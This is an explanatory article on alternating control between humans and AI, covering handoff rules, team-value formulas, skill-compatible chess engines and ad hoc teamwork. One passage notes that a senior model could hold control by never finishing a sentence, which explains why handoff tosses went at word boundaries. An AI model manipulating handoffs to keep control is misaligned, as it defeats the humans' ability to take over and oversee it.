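# Alternating Control Between a Human and an AI on a Shared Task

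## What it means for a human and an AI to take turns on one task

In alternating control, two parties share a task, but exactly one acts at a time, and each continues from whatever the other left. Passing control partway through the task is called a handoff. For example, a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, writes a function, runs the tests and stops. The programmer reads the result, changes two lines by hand and gives control back. A pilot and an autopilot also work this way, as do two chess players who take turns moving for the same side.

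Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted around 45 seconds, and that by January 2026 about one turn in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Anthropic also had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by users according to their apparent reason. In 32% the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in only 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. So people coding with an agent alternate control with it some of the time, but for much of the rest they direct while the agent does the work.

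Taking turns becomes awkward when the AI is much stronger than the human, because the action the AI would follow up best may be one the human cannot follow up at all. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem among chess players who adopt an engine's recommended move and then cannot find the continuation that made it good.

### Sharing, advising and delegating

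In shared control, both parties' inputs go into a single action at the same moment. A person pushes a joystick to move a robot arm, software that has guessed the target computes its own command, and the arm executes a mixture. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula, a weighted sum:

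$$u_{final} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{human} + \alpha\,u_{AI}$$

Here $u_{human}$ and $u_{AI}$ are the two commands, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the AI's command. Suppose the human commands 10 centimetres per second to the left, the AI commands 20 to the right, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The arm moves right at 5 centimetres per second, which neither asked for. Alternating control is the special case in which $\alpha$ can only be 0 or 1. Either the human or the AI then determines each action alone, so a bad command is carried out in full.

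The distinction between sharing and trading control comes from research on remote-controlled machines. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan introduced supervisory control, in which a person sets intermediate goals and a distant machine reaches some of them by itself. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, recalls that this offered a way around transmission delay. An operator whose camera picture arrives late has to move, stop and wait to see what happened, while a machine with a goal and its own sensors can react on the spot. Once the machine could do part of the job alone, the work had to be divided between it and the operator. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) defines sharing as both being active at once, and trading as "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is" (quoted in Abbink, Carlson and colleagues,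 2018, *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*).

Traded control is still the usual name for alternating control in robotics, but researchers disagree on whether it is a form of shared control. Abbink and colleagues exclude it because the human leaves the loop and has to get back in later. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) includes it under the name control switching. *Human Preferences and Robot Constraints Aware Shared Control* (2023) uses the term "alternating shared control" for a grasping system with separate manual and automatic phases. It cites a comparison by Maeda in which users found alternation easier than continuous blending and performed equally well with either. The field of shared autonomy, which studies how an operator and an automatic assistant jointly control one machine, covers both alternation and blending.

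Some of the confusion between trading and sharing control comes from how finely the task is divided. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes how airline pilots steer both laterally and vertically during takeoff, often leave vertical steering to the automation in the climb, and hand over both in cruise. Vertical navigation, taken alone, alternates between pilot and machine, but during the climb both control the aircraft at once, and Inagaki classes that division as a type of sharing. *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* describes a single robot that offers both modes. In shared mode, the operator and the tracking software command different directions of motion, and in traded mode, control passes from one to the other.

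Advice differs from both, since the human still takes every action and may ignore the AI's suggestions. Full delegation is the opposite case, in which the human hands over the task once and has no later turn. Inagaki reproduces a ten-step scale, originally from Sheridan and Verplank, that runs between these extremes. At step 4 the computer suggests one action. At step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at step 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at step 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. The scale describes who decides on a single action, so it cannot represent an order of turns.

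Approval is the arrangement most easily mistaken for turn-taking. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) separates proposing an action from executing it, so the same suggestion can count as advice or as a request for authorization, depending on what has to happen before it takes effect. Claude Code by default asks before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A programmer who clicks "approve" forty times has had forty chances to veto an action but has written nothing. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. In such a session, the agent holds control until it stops or the user interrupts.

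### How control changes hands

The simplest rule for taking turns is a fixed order. In pair Go, two partners on each side play in strict rotation. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language models that wrote a mathematical solution together, switching at every line break so that each wrote one reasoning step at a time.

A coin toss can instead decide whose turn it is. In the team chess of Hamade and colleagues, a fair coin before each move determines whether the stronger engine (the senior) or the weaker one (the junior) plays it, and the two may not consult. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to text, with a toss whenever a new unit such as a word begins. The randomness is meant to encourage the senior to leave positions that the junior can handle, since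 the junior may have to make the next move.

Even a coin toss for control can be manipulated, because somebody's output determines when the toss takes place. Jiao and colleagues placed the tosses at word boundaries during training because, if they came only at the ends of sentences, the senior could keep control by never finishing a sentence. Avoiding a toss at word boundaries would mean never starting a new word, which is much harder in fluent text.

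Control also passes on request. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so 35% of the time to offer the user a choice between approaches and 12% of the time to ask for missing credentials or access. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Cars with automated lane keeping also have to make such requests. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a system that drives in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, and the regulation behind it requires that the car be able to stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that Mercedes and BMW have for now given up Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but can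 ask the driver to take over.

One party can seize control without the other asking it to. People new to Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with experienced users approving less in advance and stepping in more. Machines can also seize control. Inagaki gives the example of a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that first warns the pilot to pull up and, if the pilot does not respond, takes over and flies the escape manoeuvre.

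Sometimes neither the human nor the machine chooses who has control. In another of Inagaki's cases, a crew has prepared an automatic landing when the air traffic controller sends them to a different runway that lacks the equipment for one. The pilots have to disengage the autopilot and fly by hand, although neither their performance nor the autopilot's has changed.

A single system can mix these rules, often giving one party more power over the switch than the other. In the scheme of *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can take control from the machine unilaterally, but control passes from the human to the machine only if both agree. The right to decide who acts is thus separate from skill at the task, and the less skilled party may well hold it.

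### States, policies and values

Suppose an operator with a joystick and an automatic controller take turns moving one robot arm to pack glass jars into a crate. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the position of every jar and whose turn it is. An action is something the party in control can do in that state, such as setting a jar in the near left corner. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. An operator who sets a jar down upright nine times in ten and tips it otherwise has a policy, even if no one has written it down.

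The AI's estimate of that policy is its partner model. For chess, such models already exist in the Maia engines, which learned from millions of online games to play like people of a given strength. Hamade and colleagues mostly used the weakest version as the junior. It imitates players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the site Lichess.

The value of an action, or Q-value, is the total result to expect after taking it. In the standard notation of Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, it is

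$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

$T$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$, and $R$ is the immediate reward. $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, meaning the reward still to be gained from there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

Much of the difficulty of alternating control comes from $V$, because the remaining reward depends on who will be acting. Suppose the reward is the number of jars that end up intact in the crate, and the automatic controller must choose between packing tightly and packing loosely. Working alone, it would fit 12 jars by packing tightly and 10 by packing loosely. If the operator takes every other turn and breaks jars in narrow gaps, a tight start yields 8 intact jars on average and a loose start yields 9, so the operator's later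 turns make the loose start the better choice.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to get a good policy without writing it by hand. The system makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. West and colleagues scored their language models only on whether the final answer to a school mathematics problem was correct. A controller that practised packing crates without an operator would learn to pack tightly, and would still do so when it first worked with one.

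Games need a score for the whole contest. Team chess uses the win share, $(W + D/2)/n$, where $W$ is the number of wins and $D$ the number of draws in $n$ games. A team with 550 wins and 100 draws in 1,000 games has a win share of 60%, and evenly matched teams score 50% each. The win share measures how the pair performs together, so an engine can improve its team's win share even if it is the weaker player on its own.

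### Adapting, repairing and overriding

In the crate example, the stronger partner can adapt to the weaker one, repair its mistakes or override it. The automatic controller adapts when it chooses its action based on what the operator is likely to do next, as when it leaves wide gaps because the operator will probably need them. Repair means correcting a mistaken action, undoing it or compensating for it. For example, if the operator sets a jar down leaning against its neighbour, the controller can straighten it on its next turn. The controller overrides the operator when it replaces the operator's action with its own without the operator's agreement at that moment. If the operator steers the gripper straight at a standing jar, for instance, the software can discard the joystick command and move the gripper elsewhere.

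Adapting happens before the mistake and requires a decent model of the operator, since leaving gaps for a careful operator wastes space. Repair can wait until the mistake is visible, but it cannot fix a broken jar. An override can save the jar, but it takes away the operator's turn and depends on the software correctly judging that the operator was wrong. The operator may have been reaching for a cracked jar that the camera missed.

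Some settings don't allow all of this. In team chess, the senior can adapt and repair, but it cannot replace a move assigned to the junior by coin toss.

### Who studies alternation, and who studies blending

Strict alternation is the rule in team chess, in pair Go, in the experiments on handoffs between language models, and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game whose players see everyone's cards except their own and take turns giving hints or playing. Hamade and colleagues contrast their chess work with most earlier research on human-AI collaboration, where both parties act simultaneously on related tasks. The best-known test bed for simultaneous action is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks move around one kitchen. Hamade and colleagues also study a borderline case, "hand and brain" chess, in which the stronger engine names a type of piece and the weaker one picks the move, so the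 two build each action together. Robotics systems mostly blend human and machine control, though Farhadi and colleagues also list schemes that switch control at set points in a task.

Results from shared control, where human and AI inputs are blended, may not carry over to traded control, where the two take turns. An AI that contributes to every command can correct a mistake while it is still small, and the human stays engaged throughout. When they take turns, the AI takes over with the mistake uncorrected, and the human may return to a situation that has changed. Abbink and colleagues list problems that aviation has had with traded control for decades, including lost skills, overreliance and poor awareness of the situation. They suspect that shared control would ease many of these problems, but admit that solid evidence is lacking because researchers have usually compared it only with manual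 control. They also think traded control is preferable when the human has enough time to re-engage with the task.

Another gap in the experiments that do alternate control is that the weaker partner is usually a program. Maia stands in for a club player, and an older or smaller language model stands in for a person reading the AI's reasoning. These programs' turns can also be far shorter than any human's. In a proof, for example, a coin flip can hand over control for a single word. West and colleagues alternated control only during training and then tested the senior model alone, so their accuracy figures measure how well it works without a partner after training with one. Jiao and colleagues tested the senior and junior together.

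## Adapting: choosing moves that a weaker partner can follow

The controller in the crate example leaves wide gaps because the operator will take every other turn. To make such choices in general, an AI needs to score each action by its team value, which is the expected result when the partner will take some of the later turns. An action's solo value is the expected result when the AI carries on alone.

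### Team value

Suppose the AI takes an action and the task reaches a new state $s'$. Who acts next may be uncertain, and so is what that party will do. The value of $s'$ to the team is an average over both:

$$V_{team}(s')=\sum_{i}P(i\mid s')\sum_{b}\pi_i(b\mid s')\,Q_{team}(s',b)$$

Here $i$ is either the AI or the partner, $P(i\mid s')$ is the probability that $i$ acts next, and $\pi_i(b\mid s')$ is the probability that $i$ then chooses action $b$. Putting $V_{team}$ into the standard formula for the value of an action gives

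$$Q_{team}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{team}(s')\bigr]$$

Each formula refers to the other, because the next action also leads to a next state. A program can apply them repeatedly until the task ends, or stop after a few steps and use an estimate. If the AI is certain to act at every later turn, the partner no longer affects the result, which is the solo value. In a game, the same average includes the opponent's turns, using the opponent's own policy.

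*Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same formulas for a simulated car that a human and a program take turns driving. It counts penalties instead of rewards and adds a penalty for giving control to either party.

A small example shows how far the two values can differ. The AI has a sharp move and a quiet move. The sharp move wins 95% of the time if the next player on the team finds the right follow-up, and 30% of the time if not. The quiet move wins 75% or 65%. If $q$ is the probability that the next player finds the follow-up, then

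$$\text{sharp}=0.95q+0.30(1-q)=0.30+0.65q$$

$$\text{quiet}=0.75q+0.65(1-q)=0.65+0.10q$$

The AI itself always finds the follow-up, and its partner finds it 40% of the time.

| Who moves next | Chance of the follow-up | Sharp move wins | Quiet move wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| The partner | 40% | 56% | 69% |
| Either, by coin toss | 70% | 75.5% | 72% |

The two moves are equally good when $0.30+0.65q=0.65+0.10q$, which gives $q\approx 0.64$. The AI should play the quiet move if its partner finds the follow-up less often than that. If a coin decides who moves next, the AI gets to follow up its own idea half the time, so the sharp move is better as long as the partner finds the follow-up at least 27% of the time.

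That holds for a sharp move that needs a single follow-up. Suppose it needs two in a row, with a new toss before each, and missing either one drops the team's chance of winning to 30%. The chance of finding both is $0.7\times 0.7=49\%$, so the sharp move wins about 62% of the time and the quiet one is better, even though the sharp move's solo value is still 95%. The longer the precise sequence, the less accurately the solo value predicts the team's result.

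This only works if the partner model supplies probabilities. A model that outputs only the partner's most likely move would predict a miss in the example, treating the 40% as zero. With a coin toss next, $q$ would then be 50%, and the AI would rate the sharp move at 62.5% and the quiet move at 70%. It would play the quiet move and lose 3.5 percentage points.

### Why a strong player's own evaluation misleads

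A chess engine's evaluation of a position rests on a sequence of best moves by both sides. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how likely a player is to find such a sequence. If the best move is better than the second best by $\Delta$, measured in hundredths of a pawn, the probability of choosing the best one is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

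$\Delta_0$ is the gap at which a given player picks the better move about 73% of the time. Barthelemy sets it at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. The probability of finding the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the best move is half a pawn better at each of eight half-moves (a half-move, or ply, is one move by one side), an expert finds all eight about 95% of the time, an intermediate player 8% and a beginner 2%.

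These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The three values of $\Delta_0$ are rough estimates, the formula considers only the best two moves, and a move that is half a pawn worse usually doesn't lose the game. But positions without an obvious best move are common. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, Barthelemy found that about 64% of positions were within one pawn of equality, and in those positions sequences were often hard to find even at the expert setting.

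An AI that learned by practising alone, like the crate controller, has this problem because of how it was trained. A related result holds for single predictions, where there is no next move. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that the best model for handling every case is generally not the best one once humans take some of the cases. Intuitively, a model with limited capacity has to compromise between cases, and it doesn't need to do so for cases that a person will handle. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for AI advice that a person may accept or reject.

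Straitouri and colleagues study sequences of actions, where one driver's action determines the situation the other faces. They trained the driving program together with the rule that decides who drives. In simulation, the pair did better than an extension of an earlier method, which only learned to switch between a human and programs trained for full automation. Some of that advantage may come from better decisions about who drives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gain from adapting the program's own actions. Chess allows a cleaner test because a coin flip can decide who moves.

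### Team chess with a strong and a weak engine

Hamade and colleagues set two teams against each other, each with a senior and a junior engine. In their coin-flip format, where a toss decides which teammate makes each move, the senior can influence the junior only through the positions it leaves on the board.

In hand and brain, the senior is the brain, which names the type of piece, and the junior is the hand, which chooses the move. If $M_k$ is the set of legal moves with piece type $k$, the brain should compare

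$$V(k)=\sum_{b\in M_k}\pi_{junior}(b\mid s,k)\,Q_{team}(s,b)$$

for the different types. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move that wins 80% of the time. The junior would find it one time in four, and would otherwise make a knight move that wins 40%. Naming the knight is then worth 50%. If every rook move wins 60%, the brain should name the rook, although the best move belongs to the knight. Although the engines share each move, the senior needs the same kind of partner model as in the coin-flip format.

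The strong engine is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to DeepMind's AlphaZero. It chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising lines of play and averages the results. A neural network gives each move a prior probability and estimates the winning chances in each position. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, gives the rule by which searches of this type pick the next move to explore. They take the one with the highest

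$$\bar{r}_a+c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

For a move $a$, $\bar{r}_a$ is its average result so far, $p_a$ is the prior probability the network gives it, and $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The total number of tries for all moves in the position is $n$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high prior probability and that the search has rarely tried. The rule does not account for a partner, so Leela searches as though both sides will keep playing at its own level.

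The juniors are the Maia engines, which imitate human players of a given rating. Before Maia, the usual way to get a human-like opponent was to weaken a strong engine. The chess site Lichess did this by limiting how many moves ahead the engine Stockfish could search, according to CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia. An engine weakened this way does not necessarily make the mistakes that people make, and a senior that adapts to its partner needs to predict those mistakes.

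Hamade and colleagues used older versions of Leela and Maia, and both engines have since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network architecture added over 100 rating points to Leela. Maia-3, which uses the same architecture, matches the human's actual move 57.1% of the time on a standard set of positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia.

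### Three designs for an adapted senior

The tree agent searches using move probabilities from Maia, the model of the weak player, in place of $p_a$. The search spends most of its effort on moves that a club player would consider, so the results it averages come from lines the junior could plausibly play. But it rarely examines strong moves that club players overlook.

The expectation agent calculates a short version of team value directly. It looks two half-moves ahead and picks the move with the best expected outcome. For the coin-flip format, a two-ply expectation can take this form:

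$$E(a)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{b}\pi_i(b\mid s_a)\;\sum_{j}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\pi_j(c\mid s_{ab})\;v(s_{abc})$$

After the senior's move $a$, either the senior or the junior of the opposing team ($i$) replies with $b$. Then either member of the senior's own team ($j$) answers with $c$, and $v$ is the estimated chance of winning from there. Each factor of one half is the probability that a coin toss picks that player. Two half-moves is a very shallow search for a chess engine, so the agent can miss threats that a deeper search would find. But it covers each junior's next turn, when a single blunder can decide the game.

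The third design trains the senior by reinforcement learning on many games in the team format. The senior doesn't need a formula for the junior's behaviour, because it learns from results that the junior's habits have already affected. West and colleagues took their method for training language models from this design.

Designs that use a search or an expectation require an explicit model of the junior, but a programmer can replace that model without retraining the senior. The trained agent requires a junior that is available for a very large number of games, so in practice the junior has to be a program.

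### Better partners and worse players

Hamade and colleagues measured each adapted senior by its team's win share against a team with Leela as the senior. The expectation agent's team scored 66.5% in the coin-flip format, and the tree agent's team scored about 60% in hand and brain.

They also had the same agents play ordinary chess alone against Leela. The expectation agent scored 14% and the tree agent 0.5%.

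The usual rating formula converts a win share $w$ into a rating difference of $400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$ points. By this formula, replacing Leela with the expectation agent made the team about 120 points stronger, although the agent is about 315 points weaker than Leela when it plays alone. The tree agent made the team about 70 points stronger, although it is about 920 points weaker than Leela when it plays alone. For comparison, Monroe and colleagues note that a new release of a major chess engine rarely beats the previous one by more than 50 points.

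The solo scores partly reflect testing the agents outside the conditions they were built for. An expectation agent averages over a junior's moves, so its assumptions are false in a game without a junior. This mismatch is also why the result matters for choosing an AI partner, since anyone who ranked these engines by their solo scores would have picked Leela and got the weaker team.

### Helping one's own junior and tricking the other one

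In team chess, an adapted senior can help its junior partner by leaving positions in which the partner's likely moves are good, and it can trick the opposing junior by setting problems that a club player tends to get wrong. Hamade and colleagues measured both effects on the juniors' play, as well as indirect effects that appear only later in the game.

Helping a partner and tricking an opponent can call for opposite moves. In the sharp-or-quiet example, the quiet move protects a partner who may miss the follow-up, but a sharp position is an advantage when the opponent has to find a difficult reply. The best position for the team is easy for its own junior and hard for the opposing junior. A senior that chooses moves only to trick the opponent will sometimes leave its partner in trouble.

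Hamade and colleagues also tested agents that only tricked or only helped. Tricking alone gave a win share of 62.5%, and helping alone gave 57.0%. The tree agent in hand and brain is a more extreme case, because it made its own hand play worse. Its team still won about 60%, so it presumably gained more from the other side's errors than it lost through its partner's.

This limits how far the chess results apply to other shared tasks. A programmer and a coding agent have no opponent to trick, and neither do an operator and a robot packing jars, so 57.0% is a better guide for them than 66.5%. Helping alone added about 50 rating points, less than half of the expectation agent's total gain. Even that figure comes from a game in which an opponent can exploit the junior's errors. Avoiding mistakes may help less in a task where they do less harm, or where the AI can repair them on its next turn.

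Tricking also has much better evidence from games with people. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, so it can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how Leela's developers trained a version for odds chess on games against an engine that imitated strong human play. Playing without a knight, this version of Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match.

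Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a harder test, with slow games, prize money and Leela starting without one rook. In 31 such games against players with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It kept the positions so complicated that the humans eventually overlooked something. In every game a human won, the human's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

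The grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes the style of play behind such results. When giving odds, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension, and the engine often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. The adapted seniors likewise play moves that are worse by the engine's own standard to get a better result against the players actually at the board. But an engine with these habits could be a terrible partner, since a human on its side would have to play every other move in the chaotic positions it creates.

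A senior needs to know how much time its partner will have, as well as how strong the partner is, because a position that defeats a player with three minutes left may be manageable with an hour. In fast games without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 against some of the world's best grandmasters, compared with 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero estimates that the quality of human play differs by about 600 points between the two speeds.

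### When the partner is not the one the AI prepared for

An AI that adapts to a model of its partner can fail when the real partner differs from that model. Hamade and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard junior with models of 23 individual human players. The median win share was 53.3%, and the advantage was statistically significant for 18 of the 23, so the adaptation also worked with other partner models. But a 53.3% share corresponds to a lead of only about 23 rating points, and it is far below the 66.5% that the expectation agent reached with the junior it was designed for.

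The 23 models were also less varied than 23 people would be. According to Carlson, the established way to build such a model is to train a Maia network further on one player's games. This raises the share of correctly predicted moves by only four to five percentage points, so the resulting model probably keeps many of the general model's habits.

The seniors also had trouble with juniors of a different skill level, and the size of the loss depended on the direction of the mismatch. The sharp-or-quiet example gives one reason to expect this. Suppose the partner is certain to move next. If the AI believes the partner finds the follow-up 80% of the time and the truth is 40%, it plays the sharp move and loses 13 percentage points compared with the quiet one. If it believes 40% and the truth is 80%, it plays the quiet move and loses 9 points compared with the sharp one. In another task, underestimating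 the partner could be the worse error.

The adaptation failed with a junior whose style differed from Maia's. Two players with the same rating can make mistakes in different positions, so an AI that has learned to avoid one player's mistakes may lead the other into theirs. To adapt to a human partner, an AI would therefore need more information than the person's rating.

Such knowledge has become easier to get. The older individual models needed at least 5,000 games per player, which few people have on record, and with about 1,000 games they were often worse than the general Maia. According to Carlson, the newer Maia4All method needs only about 20, or an evening or two of fast chess. It starts from prototype players and works out how the new player differs. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with one network and makes more coherent predictions from one level to the next, so a senior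 could revise its estimate of the partner's rating without switching models.

Very strong partners need a different model because Maia predicts a move from how the position looks and does not calculate ahead. Carlson combined Maia-3 with Stockfish's analysis of the likely moves, which raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1% for humans rated above 3000 in fast games. The gain was largest where the move Maia ranked as most likely failed for a tactical reason and the human had avoided it. A senior that relied on Maia alone would therefore underestimate an expert in the sharp positions where the estimate matters most. Below a rating of 2500, Carlson's system ran without the engine analysis and did about as well as Maia-3.

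A deeper problem is that the formula for team value treats the partner's policy as fixed. Straitouri and colleagues assume that the human's choice depends only on the current state, but acknowledge that switching control may itself make the human perform worse. They therefore train in two stages, first on records of the human acting alone and then with the human and machine taking turns. Maia has had only the equivalent of the first stage, because it learned from games in which one person made all of a side's moves and could carry out a plan from start to finish. Someone who plays every other move of a plan they did not choose may make mistakes that do not appear in records of ordinary games.

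### Tests with people

Hamade and colleagues used no human players in their experiments and left tests with people to future work. The closest later study is *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025). In it, 21 members of a local chess club played hand and brain with an ordinary Maia set to a rating of 1500. On each turn, the player chose whether to be the hand or the brain. The players' ratings ran from 400 to 2200, so the AI was the stronger partner for some and the weaker one for others. Each player's opponent was a chess program with a rating close to the player's.

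The teams won 13 games, lost 4 and drew 4, a win share of 71% when each draw counts as half a win. The players did not play comparison games alone or with another engine, so it is unclear from these results how much Maia helped. On scales from 0 to 6, the players rated their trust in the AI at 3 on average and their satisfaction at 2.7.

In this study, some of the humans adapted to the AI. After an early move by the AI lost a knight, one player often took the role of brain to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another named pieces that the AI could not easily lose, which is the same calculation that an adapted brain makes for its hand. This takes effort. A third player called it "double thinking", because the brain had to choose a piece and also work out what the AI would do with it.

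In the interviews, some players also described trying to work out why the AI had named a piece. One wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning", and another reported second-guessing. A human may read a plan into the choice and play differently because of it. For example, a brain that named the rook only because rook moves are safe could send its partner looking for an attack that isn't there. Tests with Maia juniors cannot reveal this problem, because Maia as the hand just picks a likely move with the piece it gets.

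Other public use of Maia provides little evidence about teamwork. The project's website, Maia Chess, lets anyone play hand and brain. A randomized trial on Lichess measured whether people like to play against Maia. *Maia-2* got a rematch from 41.2% of its human opponents, compared with 40.3% for the first Maia.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people played alongside both a senior adapted to them and an unadapted one. Such a test would need roughly 400 games to distinguish a win share of 57.0% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, or somewhat fewer if many are drawn. It would need about 1,800 games for the 53.3% that was typical of the individual player models. Two engines can play 1,800 games unattended, but a chess club with 21 volunteers would need each of them to play more than 80.

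## Working with an unfamiliar partner

The senior engines in team chess either had a ready-made model of their junior or practised with it for very many games. An AI that starts work with a new person usually has neither, so it has to build its model of that person from what it knows about people in general and from the turns the person takes.

### Ad hoc teamwork

AI researchers call this problem ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged their field to build an agent that could cooperate with teammates it had never met, on a task to which all of them could contribute. One of their examples was pick-up soccer, where a good player who joins a group of strangers soon notices how well they play, then plays in the centre if they are weaker or looks for a supporting role if they are better.

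In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agent has had no chance to train or agree on roles with its teammates. It cannot change how they make decisions, although its actions may influence what they do. Everyone wants the shared task to succeed, though some teammates may also have their own goals.

Stone and colleagues proposed a test for agents that work with unfamiliar partners. The tester takes a team that can do the task, replaces a random member with the candidate, and repeats this with many teams and tasks. The better teammate of two candidates is the one whose teams score more in total, regardless of how each candidate scores alone.

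Their first theoretical example had two players taking turns pulling levers that pay out random amounts. One player knows what each lever pays on average, while the other cannot reach the best lever and pulls whichever has paid best so far. The first player may do better by sometimes pulling a worse lever to show the partner what it pays. The first player can work out when to do this because it knows exactly how the partner chooses. An AI working with a new human partner has to learn how that person chooses first.

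### Inferring the partner's type

A common solution starts with a set of types, each a complete policy the partner might be following. According to Mirsky and colleagues, an expert can write these policies by hand, a program can learn them from records of earlier partners, or reinforcement learning can generate a varied population. One project took its types from programs that a large class of students wrote for an assignment.

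The AI gives each type a starting probability, often the same for all. When the partner takes action $b$ in state $s$, the AI updates the probability of each type $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta\mid h,b)=\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid s)\,P(\theta\mid h)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(b\mid s)\,P(\theta'\mid h)}$$

Here $h$ is everything the AI has seen so far, and $\pi_\theta(b\mid s)$ is the probability that a partner of type $\theta$ would take that action. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

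Take the choice between the sharp and the quiet move again, with the partner certain to move next. The partner is either a strong player, who finds a difficult follow-up 80% of the time, or a weak one, who finds it 30% of the time. The AI starts by treating the two types as equally likely. Then the partner faces a difficult position and finds the right reply. The probability of the strong type rises to

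$$\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.3\times 0.5}\approx 73\%$$

The chance that the partner will find the next follow-up is now $0.73\times 0.8+0.27\times 0.3$, or about 66%. The sharp move is better when this chance is above 64%, so it is now just over the threshold.

| What the AI has seen | Partner is strong | Partner finds the follow-up | Sharp move wins | Quiet move wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
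| Nothing yet | 50% | 55% | 65.8% | 70.5% |
| One reply found | 73% | 66% | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| One found, one missed | 43% | 52% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| One missed | 22% | 41% | 56.7% | 69.1% |

The types differ so much that the AI learns a lot from a few turns. One good reply changes its choice, and one miss afterwards changes it back. If the strong type found 60% and the weak type 50%, the AI would need dozens of observations to tell them apart, but confusing them would also do less harm.

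In general, the AI calculates the team value of each action under every type and averages the results, weighted by each type's current probability. In longer tasks, many methods do this with Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search Leela uses, and draw the partner's simulated actions from the types, so each type has to be a policy that a program can run. Other methods prepare a good response to each type in advance and choose among those responses. Mirsky and colleagues note that this works better for very large or continuous tasks, while search works better for a team with a new combination of members.

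Newer work defines partner types less rigidly. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns a range of strategies from data and estimates during play which one a teammate is using. *RECOLLAB* has a language model classify partners from short traces of their behaviour, guided by a written rubric and stored examples. An explicit partner model may not be necessary. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies simple neural networks with memory, which can learn to model their partners without any component designed for it.

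### Partners outside the set

Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the types in the set. Evidence against one type therefore raises the combined probability of the others, even if the partner resembles none of them.

Suppose the partner always finds a follow-up that captures a piece, but finds a quiet retreat only 10% of the time. The AI still classes partners only as strong or weak, so after watching this one find eight captures in a row, it is 99.96% sure that the partner is strong. If it plays a sharp move whose follow-up is a retreat, it expects to win 82% of the time. It would actually win 36.5% of the time, compared with 66% for the quiet move.

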